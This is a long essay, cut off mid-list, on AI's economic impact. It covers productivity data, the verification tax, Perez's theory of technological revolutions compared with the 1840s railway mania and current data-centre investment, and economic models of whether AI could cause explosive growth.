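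In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor again argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people deploy it, not when a laboratory develops it, so governments and organisations have many chances to shape the outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself.

### Why AI might spread faster

Critics of this argument can reply that AI, unlike electric power, needs no new buildings or wiring in the workplace, and that a better model can reach every customer on the day of its release. This explains the user numbers well, but it doesn't explain why so many firms with computers still make little use of AI.

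AI could also do some of the reorganising that often takes companies months, such as connecting old databases and rewriting procedures. It couldn't change a licensing law or persuade two departments to merge, so obstacles like these would account for a larger share of the remaining delay.

The strongest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that an AI system that does a whole job would need fewer complements than a tool that does a tenth of it. If AI only drafts letters for an insurance clerk, someone must decide who checks the letters and what the clerk does with the time saved. A system that handles a claim from the first letter to the final payment could fit into the company's existing procedures, much as a new employee does. It would still need access to the company's accounts and someone to answer for its mistakes, but a company could arrange these once and then run thousands of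 copies.

How much of this argument a reader accepts depends on how capable they expect AI to become. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's account of how people and AI will divide the work excludes "superintelligent" AI, which they consider incoherent as usually described. A reader who thinks such systems are possible has little reason to accept that part of the argument.

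Since April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about adoption have held up better than their claims about invention. They expected a long gap between what AI can do and what it changes, and the business surveys show one. But models learned to handle much longer software tasks and to prove famous conjectures while most firms were barely using them. In programming and mathematics, a computer can check many of the answers, so models can practise without customers. Computers can't check work in nursing and management this way, so the argument that AI must learn by doing may still hold there.

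Weak effects on the economy so far don't refute *AI 2027* either. It describes AI speeding up AI research before transforming other industries, so national statistics could change late in that scenario too.

### The productivity figures of 2025 and 2026

American productivity has grown respectably in recent years. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published in December, gives these growth rates for output per hour in businesses outside farming:

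| Period | Growth, per cent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3 |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

In the third quarter, productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, or about 1.2% within the quarter. The bureau's first estimate was 3.6%, and such a large revision within a month makes the figure weak evidence of a new era of faster growth. The bureau also raised its full-year estimate from the 2.1% reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In manufacturing, output per hour fell slightly over the year.

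Productivity has grown 0.8 percentage points a year faster since 2019 than in the previous business cycle. The current cycle began three years before ChatGPT was released. Carollo and colleagues conclude that most of the acceleration came before today's AI and that AI's effect still appears small, but they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity eventually.

Economists have also looked for AI's influence by comparing industries. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries that had adopted more AI had faster productivity growth. But a few industries accounted for most of the national improvement since late 2022, and differences in AI adoption explained little of that improvement. Soto and his co-authors grouped industries by how much of their work AI could affect. The most exposed group, which includes finance and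 information, tended to have faster growth, but the differences between the groups had been fairly stable over time. If AI were already having a large effect, those differences should be growing.

The economist Alex Imas had earlier found no gains from AI in the national statistics, but in March 2026, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he took a large upward revision of the data as a sign that gains were beginning to appear. By September, Moll and Imas (2026) were arguing in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that an explosion in capabilities was already under way but would affect growth only with "long and variable lags".

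For AI to explain the whole 0.8-point acceleration in productivity growth, the share of working hours that involve AI would have to rise by roughly 3.2 percentage points every year. This assumes that AI saves a quarter of the time whenever people use it, and that they spend the saved time producing more. Over four years, a share of 3% would have to become about 16%. That is quite possible for programmers, but much harder to believe of the whole workforce, which includes builders, waiters and nurses. If AI saved half the time, the share would need to rise by only 1.6 points a year.

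### Frey's doubts

The Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects AI to do less for productivity than computers did in the late 1990s. In spring 2026, official figures showed that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 1.8% at the end of 2025. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), Frey preferred a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that removes the effect of using workers and machines more intensively. By that measure, productivity grew only 0.2% over the year.

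Frey's explanation is what he calls the verification tax. A spreadsheet does its sums correctly, and a search engine finds documents that exist, but AI can invent a plausible court case. Someone who knows the subject must then check the result. The net saving is

$$\text{time saved on the draft}-\text{time spent checking it}.$$

If a lawyer would need ten hours to write a motion and spends six checking an AI's version, the firm saves four hours. If the lawyer has to retrace every argument and look up every case, the firm may save no time. In Frey's example, opposing lawyers found citations that AI had made up in an emergency motion that the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had filed in a bankruptcy case.

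The experiments Frey cites fit this pattern. Customer support workers, whose tasks were standardised and whose answers were easy to judge, became about 14% more productive with an AI assistant, and novices gained the most. Experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects took about 19% longer with AI, partly because they had to review and correct its work. The programming trial used tools from early 2025, so it is poor evidence about the agents of late 2026.

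The verification tax is real, but it may not last. A company that trusts a system enough to check only one result in ten avoids most of the checking, and people trust calculators enough that they rarely check them at all. Computers can also do much of the checking in programming and mathematics. The tax should persist longest in fields such as law and medicine, where errors are serious and hard to spot. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect adoption to be slowest in these fields.

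In November 2026 Frey still held this view. Partridge's *Carl Benedikt Frey* (2026), an interview in *MoneyWeek*, appeared under Frey's advice not to "expect AI to work miracles" and gave his reasons why new technology doesn't necessarily raise productivity. One reason he has given before is that automating existing work brings only limited gains. At Davos in January he said on the World Economic Forum's podcast that two centuries of automation alone would have given us productive farms and cheap textiles, but no vaccines, aeroplanes or computers. Diane Coyle, an economist at Cambridge, makes a similar point in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Economists studying AI mostly estimate how much it could raise productivity, and rarely ask what people would want the extra output for.

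## How investment booms paid for railways and now pay for data centres

AI has so far done little for national productivity, yet a few companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres to run it. The economic historian Carlota Perez thinks that major technologies usually spread through a speculative boom, in which investors fund the new infrastructure. In her theory, many of them then lose their money in a crash, but the infrastructure survives and the rest of the economy benefits from it.

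### Perez's five revolutions

Perez published the theory in a 2002 book, *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, and Perez's *Finance and technical change* (2004) gives a shorter version. It has five steps:

1. Firms run out of profitable ways to improve an older set of technologies, and investors look for somewhere else to put their money.
2. A new technology cluster appears, usually with a cheap input that most industries can use, such as coal, oil or microchips.
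3. In the installation period, which lasts 20 to 30 years, investors back new companies and new infrastructure. Early successes attract speculators, and share prices lose touch with profits.
4. The boom ends in a crash. In the slump that follows, governments create new rules and institutions, as they did with welfare states after the 1930s.
5. In the deployment period, which lasts another 20 to 30 years, the technology spreads through the whole economy and far more people share the gains. Perez calls this a golden age.

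Perez thinks the speculators are necessary. Established firms have their money, skills and suppliers in the old technology, and cautious bankers tend to judge new projects by the old standards, so radically different projects need bolder and sometimes reckless financiers.

| Revolution | Start | Crash |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton machinery, factories and canals | 1771 | 1790s |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | Late 1840s |
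| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | 1875 | Early 1890s |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | 1929 |
| Computing and telecommunications | 1971 | 2000, to which Perez later added 2008 |

The first two both began during what most historians call the Industrial Revolution.

### The railway mania

People who compare AI with an earlier boom most often choose the British railway mania of the 1840s. Railway companies needed Parliament's permission to make landowners sell, so the mileage Parliament authorised shows how the excitement grew. It rose from 91 miles in 1843 to 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846.

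Railway investors paid a small deposit, perhaps £1 on a £20 share, and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. Construction spending therefore kept rising for two years after share prices began to fall in 1845. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010) puts railway investment at £43.9 million in 1847, the peak year. That was 7.3% of Britain's gross domestic product of £604 million, and half of all investment in the country.

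By the end of 1849, the best-known index of railway shares had fallen 64% from its level in the summer of 1845. According to *The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), the main reason was that the new lines cost too much and earned too little. Promoters had promised that a mile of railway would cost about £20,000 to build and take in £2,000 a year. If running costs were 40% of revenue, investors would earn 6% a year. Instead, the new lines cost £30,000 to £40,000 a mile and mostly took in £1,000 to £1,500 a year, which gives a return of 1.5 to 3%. George Hudson, the "Railway King", falsified accounts and stole from his shareholders, but fraud like his only hid the poor returns for a while.

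Nearly all the money for the railways came from individuals, including Charles Darwin and John Stuart Mill. Charlotte Brontë's shares in one of George Hudson's lines originally cost £50 each, rose to £120 and then fell to £20. *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012) rejects the popular idea that the typical investor was a gullible amateur.

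Investors in the 1840s also had reason to be optimistic, because they remembered that critics had been wrong about an earlier railway mania in the 1830s. Share prices had collapsed and the critics had called the whole industry a fraud, but investors who held on eventually earned more than they would have from government bonds.

Campbell and Turner argue in *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* that the established railways built new lines and bought other companies mainly to defend their positions, even though shareholders lost a great deal. Google and Microsoft may be in a similar situation today, since a rival with much better AI could take their customers.

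The mania left Britain with a national railway network. Track in service grew from 2,240 miles in 1844 to 6,890 in 1851, although companies built only about half of the roughly 8,000 miles that Parliament approved during the mania. The network was inefficient. By 1914 Britain had about 20,000 miles of railway, but a later study by Mark Casson designed an alternative that needed only 13,000 (Odlyzko, 2016). *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) reports that William Quinn, a historian of bubbles, blames this inefficiency on the way Britain paid for its railways, which he contrasts with the central planning common in Europe. But Odlyzko thinks planners in the 1840s would probably have done even worse, because hardly anyone then understood what the demand for railways would be.

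### What AI companies are spending and earning

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, calculates that their plans for the whole year total between $720 billion and $740 billion. The research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

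How this compares with the railways depends on what one counts:

| Spending | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| British railways, 1847 | 7.3% |
| British railways, average for 1844–50 | 4.1% |
| American computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings, third quarter of 2026 | 2.5% |
| American AI infrastructure, forecast average to 2032 | 3.6% |

The 2.5% figure comes from *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026). It includes ordinary office computers, and the same categories averaged 1.3% between 2009 and 2024, so the boom has added about 1.2 percentage points. The 3.6% figure is an estimate presented at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) points out that it far exceeds what the United States spent on its railways, highways, power grid or telecoms networks. Britain's spending on railways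 in the 1840s was at least as high, even averaged over seven years.

AI revenue is growing fast but from a low base. Peck reports a calculation by the Stanford economists Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings that the largest data-centre owners have spent nearly $1 trillion more since 2024 than they have taken in from AI. To make the investment pay, the owners would need to triple or quadruple their AI revenue next year and in every year of the following decade. This presumably means reaching three or four times today's revenue and staying there, since tripling it every year for ten years would multiply it by 59,000.

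That is a lot to ask of an average company, but some AI companies have grown faster. Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading in November, and the company was worth about $1.76 trillion by the end of the first day. But investors are nervous. AI shares fell sharply in October after a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, 2026).

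Adding the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI to that of the data-centre owners can count the same dollar twice, because money Anthropic pays Amazon for computing can appear in both companies' sales. The important figure is how much people outside the industry pay.

### Debt and circular deals

At first the four big technology companies paid for data centres out of their profits, but that is getting harder. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Global Rift reports that these three, Microsoft and Oracle have together borrowed $326 billion this year, three times last year's total.

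Losses from a failed investment can spread further when companies borrow the money than when they sell shares. The owner of a worthless share loses money, but if a company can't repay a loan, its lender may also fail and stop lending to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. Quinn told Harford that a bursting bubble does limited damage when banks stay out of it, as they did in the 1840s. That example is less reassuring the more the AI boom relies on debt.

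Another risk comes from circular deals, in which a supplier invests in a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which then buys $10 billion worth of chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chip maker reports sales of $10 billion and a profit of $6 billion, though no outside customer has paid for anything. It also owns part of the AI company, so both gain if the AI company does well, but if it fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and its customer.

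Such deals can be sensible, and Detroit Edison's loans of motors to factories served a similar purpose. But circular deals make demand look stronger than it is, and they make the companies financially dependent on one another. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion, and notes that the chip designer Nvidia is on both sides of these arrangements. Anthropic owes about $111 billion of its total to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, which both own shares in Anthropic.

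Global Rift reports that Anthropic cannot cancel roughly 80% of its commitments. These contracts resemble the instalments that railway shareholders owed. If AI shares crashed, data centre construction would probably continue for a year or two, as railway construction did after 1845, because companies have already promised to pay for it.

### Track lasts longer than chips

A railway built in the 1840s could still be carrying trains a century later because, although the iron rails wore out, the land, bridges, tunnels and embankments lasted. Much of the money spent on a data centre goes on equipment that won't last that long.

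Google told investors in October that about 65% of its recent spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to forty years. If a company spent $100 billion in these proportions and its buildings lasted twenty years on average, its assets would lose about $12.6 billion of value a year, which the company would have to earn back before it made a profit. A railway that cost the same and lasted fifty years would lose $2 billion a year.

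If a crash came and the company bought nothing new, about $25 billion of its original $100 billion would be left six years later, all of it in buildings and their power supply.

The six-year life is an accounting estimate, and many chips will still work after that. But if the computing that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a new chip after six years will do eight times as much for the same money. Old chips can earn a good return while computing is scarce. They would lose value fastest in a slump, when computing would be plentiful.

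Railway investors lost their money, but the country got its railways. The same consolation applies to perhaps a third of the spending on AI. The boom will also leave behind trained models and better algorithms, which don't wear out, although newer ones soon overtake them. Buildings with a working grid connection may be the most valuable remains, because electricity is slow to obtain.

### Is AI a new revolution?

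Perez argued in Project Syndicate that AI is part of the computing revolution that began with the microprocessor in 1971, rather than a sixth revolution, because it depends on the internet and powerful chips. She compares AI with plastics, which entered almost every industry from the 1930s onwards but were part of the age of oil and mass production. She likewise treats electricity as part of the age of steel, because generators and long-distance cables needed cheap steel. AI might prepare the way for a sixth revolution in which it combines with biotechnology and new materials.

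Burnett, in *Understanding Technological Revolutions*, accepts Perez's framework but treats AI as the core of a new revolution. The framework itself supports this. Perez gives cars and computers their own revolutions even though mass-produced cars needed steel and computers need electricity, so dependence on an earlier technology doesn't disqualify AI. AI also has most of the features in her definition: a cluster of related technologies, a vast new infrastructure, and an increasingly cheap input that every industry uses, in this case mental work.

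Perez could answer that computers have been mechanising mental work for fifty years. That answer was stronger when computers only followed instructions that people had written out in full. Now that AI can finish a day's skilled work without help, it is harder to compare with plastics. But each revolution she describes also brought a new way of organising firms, such as Ford's assembly line, and most firms still use AI only lightly, within their old procedures.

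If AI belongs to the computing revolution, a golden age could follow the next crash. In earlier revolutions, the main crash came about 15 to 29 years after the start. If a new revolution began with ChatGPT in 2022, the same interval would put its main crash between about 2037 and 2051, with the golden age after that.

### Does the theory predict anything?

Perez describes her model as a tool for exploring history and warns against forcing it on events. But people use it to forecast what will happen to AI, so the accuracy of its past forecasts matters.

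Railways fit this pattern well. The British economy grew strongly for about 25 years after 1850, and Crafts estimates that steam added nearly twice as much to productivity growth during this period as it had before.

Computing fits Perez's model badly. Her 2002 book treated the dot-com crash as the turning point, so a golden age should have followed. Instead, American productivity growth slowed after 2004. In 2019 she wrote that the present resembled the 1930s, with two frenzies past and no golden age yet. Stratechery contrasts this view with the book's. In August 2025 she was still waiting, and told The Irish Times, "I have not seen a golden age happening without a crash." A crash in 2027 would come 56 years after the start of the computing revolution, almost twice the longest interval in her earlier cases. One of her explanations for the delay, recorded by Wladawsky-Berger, is that people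 live longer and the older generation has been slow to hand over power. That may be right, but if the golden age can be delayed this long, the theory is very hard to refute.

Another difficulty is that Britain had too many manias. Odlyzko complains that Perez left out the railway mania of the 1830s, and says that such gaps call parts of her book into question. There were four in about forty years:

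| Mania | What investors bought | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1820s | Latin American mines and foreign government loans | Almost a complete loss |
| 1830s | Railways | Useful lines and good returns for the patient |
| 1840s | Railways | A national network and heavy losses |
| 1860s | Railways | A large but inefficient expansion, and ruin for many |

The 1820s mania cost investors £43 million, slightly over 10% of a year's GDP, as Odlyzko (2012) recounts in *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania*. The British public got very little in return. The 1860s mania came in the middle of what should have been a calm deployment period.

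Whether a boom leaves something useful behind depends on what people buy. Around 2000, telecoms companies spent roughly $100 billion on long-distance fibre-optic cables in the United States, and the cables were still there after the crash. European companies spent a similar amount on licences to use radio frequencies for mobile phones, which moved money from shareholders to governments without building anything.

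### What a crash would mean for AI

Railway shares lost 64% of their value between 1845 and 1849, even though the railways' total revenue rose by about 43% and more people were using trains than ever. The shares fell because the network had grown much faster than revenue.

An AI crash could happen in the same way. It might show that investors had expected profits too soon, that companies had borrowed too much, or that competition had passed most of the gains to customers. The last would be quite normal. Harford cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovating companies in the United States kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Cummings, one of the two Stanford economists, expects AI to produce trillions of dollars in profits eventually, but too late to justify today's spending.

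If customers cancelled their subscriptions and data centres stood idle even at low prices, that would be good evidence that AI was less useful than it had seemed, and much better evidence than a fall in share prices. Odlyzko told Harford that the comparison with railways is too favourable to AI, since people in the 1840s at least understood how railways worked and what they were for. Demand for AI is certainly harder to estimate, because it depends on what future models will be able to do, whereas a railway promoter could count the coaches on a road.

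A crash could also slow AI down, even if nothing was wrong with the technology, because developers would find it harder to raise money for chips. Other users might benefit, because bankrupt companies would sell their computing cheaply. Those bargains wouldn't last as long as cheap railway track did, since most of the chips would be out of date within a few years.

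## Whether AI could speed up economic growth as industrialisation did

Whether investors in data centres get their money back depends partly on how much AI adds to economic growth. Rich countries now grow by about 2% a year, but Moll and Imas cite much higher forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that it could reach 30% or more in the decade ahead. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles every 2.6 years, and no country at the technological frontier has ever come close to that rate.

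People who take forecasts of explosive growth seriously often reply that growth has jumped before. *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* (Clancy, 2026) reports that British output per head grew by about 0.07% a year from 1252 to 1652 and by 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, about fifteen times as fast. Outside the Beltway's *A bullish view of AI that's not so bullish* quotes estimates from *The Economist* that world output grew by 0.1% a year before 1700, 0.5% between 1700 and 1820, 1.9% by the end of the nineteenth century and 2.8% in the twentieth. They argue that because someone in 1700 would have been wrong to rule out a tenfold acceleration, nobody should rule one out now.

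### Growth modes and growth curves

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu called acceleration on roughly this scale "something of a historical norm", because farming had probably sped up growth as well. The American economist Robin Hanson had modelled this idea in 2000, dividing history into three growth modes: hunting, farming and industry. Within each mode the world economy doubles at a fairly steady pace, and each new mode has grown about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson thought this weakly suggested that a fourth mode could appear within a century and double the economy in days.

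AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* explains that, on this view, growth should stay roughly as it is until a new mode arrives, and could then become much faster. But there have been only two such changes in history, which is very little to extrapolate from.

David Roodman fitted a smooth curve instead, in a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In simplified form,

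$$\frac{1}{Y}\frac{dY}{dt}=aY^{B}.$$

The left side is the growth rate of world output $Y$, and it rises as $Y$ rises. With $B=1$, as the economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy does, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next ones take 500, 250 and 125, and infinitely many fit into 2,000 years. Roodman estimated $B$ from the data and added random shocks, since plagues and wars push any economy off a smooth path. In his middle estimate, output became infinite in 2047. Output can't become infinite, so the curve must stop fitting at some point, but growth rates could reach 10 or 30% before then.

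Kremer explains the historical acceleration of growth as a feedback loop in which more people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. Greater output stopped leading to more people when families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI might restore the loop, because an economy with more output could build more AI systems to do research even if the number of births did not rise.

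People have had good reasons to expect faster growth before and been wrong. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, imagines an economist at the end of the 1960s. Far more people were going to university, computers were helping to design better computers, and the internet was coming. The economist could have forecast that growth was about to double without seeming absurd, but American growth slumped after 1970.

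Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, doubts that growth accelerated over the long period before 1700. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC go back to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. The best-grounded data, some of it archaeological, is weakly in tension with such an acceleration. We can be confident only that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. That rise could have been a single phase change, in which case there is no evidence in the rest of history that another is due.

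An error in estimates of ancient population can reverse the apparent trend in growth rates. If the world had 5 million people in 10,000 BC, 200 million in AD 1 and 450 million in 1500, population doubled about every 1,900 years in the first period and every 1,300 years in the second, so growth accelerated. If the AD 1 figure was instead 300 million, the doubling times were about 1,700 and 2,600 years, so growth slowed.

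In reply, a reviewer of the essay's draft agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but still preferred steady acceleration as an explanation. The reviewer argued that growth kept speeding up after 1500, when the data is better, instead of jumping once to a new rate. A model with three separate growth modes also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit the data better whether or not it is true. The reviewer admitted that slow growth in recent decades counts against steady acceleration.

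The same reply explains how smooth change could produce a jump. A small sector can grow very fast for years without affecting the total. If the automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add about 5 percentage points to growth once it made up a tenth of the economy, and about 10 points a year or two later.

Historical data can't settle whether AI will cause explosive growth. Growth may have changed phase once, in which case a second change would need its own cause. It may instead have followed a smooth curve, but it seems to have left that curve around 1970. The case for explosive growth therefore depends on whether AI provides a mechanism for faster growth.

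### How fast the Industrial Revolution was

Even industrialisation brought only modest growth in absolute terms. *The Industrial Revolution Was Slower Than You Think* (Rinehart, 2026) estimates that Britain's economy grew by 2.3% a year during its fastest decades, in the mid-nineteenth century, about the same as the US economy between 2000 and 2025. Both figures include population growth. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025) reports that labour productivity grew by less than 0.4% a year between 1770 and 1830, and that the annual rate reached about 0.8% by 1860.

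Industrialisation was a revolution because growth didn't stop. At 0.07% a year, people become 7% richer in a century, while at 1.02% they become 2.8 times as rich.

The fifteenfold rise in the growth rate also depends on which dates are compared. Broadberry (2022) estimates in *British Economic Growth and Development* that output per head grew by 0.13% a year between 1086 and 1700 and by 0.48% between 1700 and 1870, which is less than four times as fast. When the earlier growth rate is near zero, a small change in it has a large effect on the ratio.

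Clancy's main objection is that a tenfold acceleration would have seemed less strange to people in 1700 than it would to us. Ten times 0.07% is only 0.7%, and British output per head fairly often grew by that much in a single year. It is much rarer today for the world economy to grow at ten times its average rate in a year. Clancy therefore measures the acceleration against the economy's normal swings. If growth typically swung by 4 points from year to year, to use a made-up figure, a lasting rise of 0.95 points was about a quarter of a typical swing, and an equivalent rise today would be a quarter of today's smaller swings. Using the real data, Clancy finds that an acceleration like Britain's would bring growth in frontier economies to about 2.8% a year.

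| How one measures Britain's acceleration | Equivalent growth in a rich country today |
|---|---|
| As a ratio, 0.07% to 1.02% | about 29% |
| As a ratio, with Broadberry's dates | about 7% |
| In percentage points | about 3% |
| Against yearly swings, as Clancy does | about 2.8% |

The first three rows assume that growth is now 2%. Clancy's measure isn't obviously the right one either, because output in medieval Britain rose and fell largely with the harvest, and the weather of the 1300s has no bearing on how much a new technology can add to growth. But the table shows that the Industrial Revolution is compatible with almost any growth forecast. Using it to support a forecast of 30% requires choosing the measure that gives the highest answer.

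### From land to labour

A better argument compares the causes. Before industrialisation, people got their food and most of their fuel (firewood), clothing (wool) and transport (horses, which needed fodder) from land. The amount of land was fixed, so a growing population had less of it per person.

In a simple model, doubling the number of people and tools while land stays the same multiplies output by $2^{1-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ measures how much production depends on land. With $\lambda=0.3$, output rises by 62%, so output per head falls by 19%. With $\lambda=0.05$, output per head falls by only 3%, which quite slow technical progress can offset.

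Coal reduced this dependence. Ironmasters who switched to coke, for example, no longer needed woodland to fuel their furnaces. In 2025 the economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson used centuries of English data to estimate that productivity began to rise around 1600, two centuries before growth took off, and that much of the later acceleration came from the declining importance of land. The population grew quickly after 1750, which should have driven up land rents, but they stayed almost flat.

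Steam engines can't have done all this, because they supplied so little power before 1830. Coal burned for heat probably mattered more at first, and so did imports of food and cotton, which let Britain use land in other countries.

Labour now limits growth in a similar way, because investment can increase the number of machines but not the number of workers. If AI and robots could do people's work, investment could increase the supply of labour too. Labour would then no longer limit production, just as land stopped limiting it during industrialisation.

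The most convincing parallel is that AI could free growth from its dependence on human labour, as industrialisation freed it from dependence on farmland, but there is little sign yet that this is happening. Labour's share of income in the United States is still about 60% and hasn't fallen much in the 2020s. Labour may also be harder to replace than farmland, because people do a much wider range of things. AI might take over office work but leave the economy dependent on electricians, nurses and the engineers who keep chip factories running. Nobody seems to have carefully measured how much human labour goes into AI itself, from mining the copper to installing the servers, which would show how close AI is to growing without human labour.

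### If machines could do all the work

Suppose they did. Each year people invest a share $s$ of output $Y$ in new machines and buildings, and a share $\delta$ of the existing capital $K$ wears out. Capital then grows at the rate

$$g=s\,\frac{Y}{K}-\delta.$$

In an ordinary economy this growth slows down, because each new machine has fewer workers to run it and so adds less to output than the last. If machines need no workers, twice as many can produce twice as much, so $Y/K$ stays constant and output keeps growing at the rate $g$.

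With 25% saving and 5% depreciation, growth depends on $Y/K$, the output per unit of capital. If it is one third, roughly the figure for rich countries today, growth is 25% × 1/3 − 5%, or about 3%. If it is one, growth is 20%. Replacing every worker with machines would therefore do little for growth if the machines were expensive relative to their output. Explosive growth requires machines that quickly produce enough to cover their cost.

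Estimates of the industrial explosion assume that they would. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses American data on what industries buy from each other, and finds that a fully automated economy could double in about a year if it concentrated on the industries it needed to copy itself. By the formula, growth of 100% a year would require $Y/K$ to be above one even if people saved everything they produced. Since people would also want things like houses and holidays, a doubling time of one year is closer to a technical limit than to a forecast.

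Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many models of this kind and conclude that fully automating production would by itself dramatically raise growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that this result is highly sensitive to the exponent $\alpha$ when output is proportional to $K^{\alpha}$, where $K$ is capital. Growth is steady only if $\alpha$ is exactly 1; it accelerates towards infinity if $\alpha$ is higher and eventually fades if $\alpha$ is lower. Scarce land and minerals would probably keep $\alpha$ below 1.

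The objection is correct, but the fading could take a very long time. If $\alpha$ is 0.9 and capital initially grows by 20% a year, then by the time capital has doubled ten times, $Y/K$ has halved and capital is growing by 7.5% a year. That takes almost sixty years, and output is then about 500 times its initial level.

### Weak links

A more serious difficulty is that machines may be able to do almost everything but not quite everything. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, call the tasks that hold back the others weak links. Take an economy with two equally important tasks, done at speeds $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose output is their harmonic mean:

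$$Y=\frac{1}{\frac{1}{2x_1}+\frac{1}{2x_2}}.$$

If both tasks run at speed 1, output is 1. Making the first task ten times faster raises output to 1.82, and making it a hundred times faster raises it to 1.98. Even if the first task becomes instant, output only doubles, because the second task still takes as long as before.

Computer chips became about a million times as powerful in forty years, but even in its best years computing added only 1.5 percentage points to annual American productivity growth. Cheap calculation was very useful, but people still had to do other work, such as driving lorries.

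With many equal tasks, making a share $\phi$ of them free multiplies output by $1/(1-\phi)$. The effect on growth then depends on how long this takes:

| Share of tasks that become free | Output | Yearly growth if it takes ten years | If it takes fifty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 7% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 4 times | 15% | 2.8% |
| 90% | 10 times | 26% | 4.7% |

So weak links don't rule out explosive growth. They make it depend on fast automation of nearly all tasks, including the awkward ones.

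Jones and Tonetti use past automation to estimate how quickly AI could speed up growth. Automation has been going on since the Industrial Revolution, as farm workers went from hoes to horse-drawn ploughs, tractors and satellite guidance. The March 2026 version of their paper finds that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the people doing comparable work. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Jones and Tonetti project that growth will accelerate, but very gradually. In the figures Coey discusses in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, output in 2040 is only 4% higher than it would have been without the acceleration, a difference of less than 0.3 percentage points a year.

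Coey thinks the paper explains past growth well but doubts that it will change the minds of AI optimists, because its basic parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years ago and have little to do with AI in particular. That seems right, since the optimists claim that AI will take over tasks much faster than tractors did, and a model whose pace of automation is estimated from tractors can't test that claim.

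Other models assume milder bottlenecks. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes one in which growth becomes explosive once AI has automated 13% of tasks. It lets plenty of one task make up for a shortage of another. With two equal tasks, output would be $\sqrt{x_1x_2}$, so making one of them a hundred times faster would multiply output by 10 instead of 1.98. The column acknowledges that this leaves out real bottlenecks, but argues that fast enough automation of new tasks could more than offset them. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% once AI does 30% of tasks, but exceeding 30% growth requires AI to do 50 to 70% of them.

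I would not put much weight on any of these thresholds, because they mostly reflect the modellers' assumptions about how easily one task can substitute for another.

### Five assumptions and a bet

Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion, and that AI's abilities are already exploding. But they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and that 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline. They list five assumptions that must all hold for double-digit growth:

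1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines make, rather than on things that need human company, messy manual work or scarce materials.
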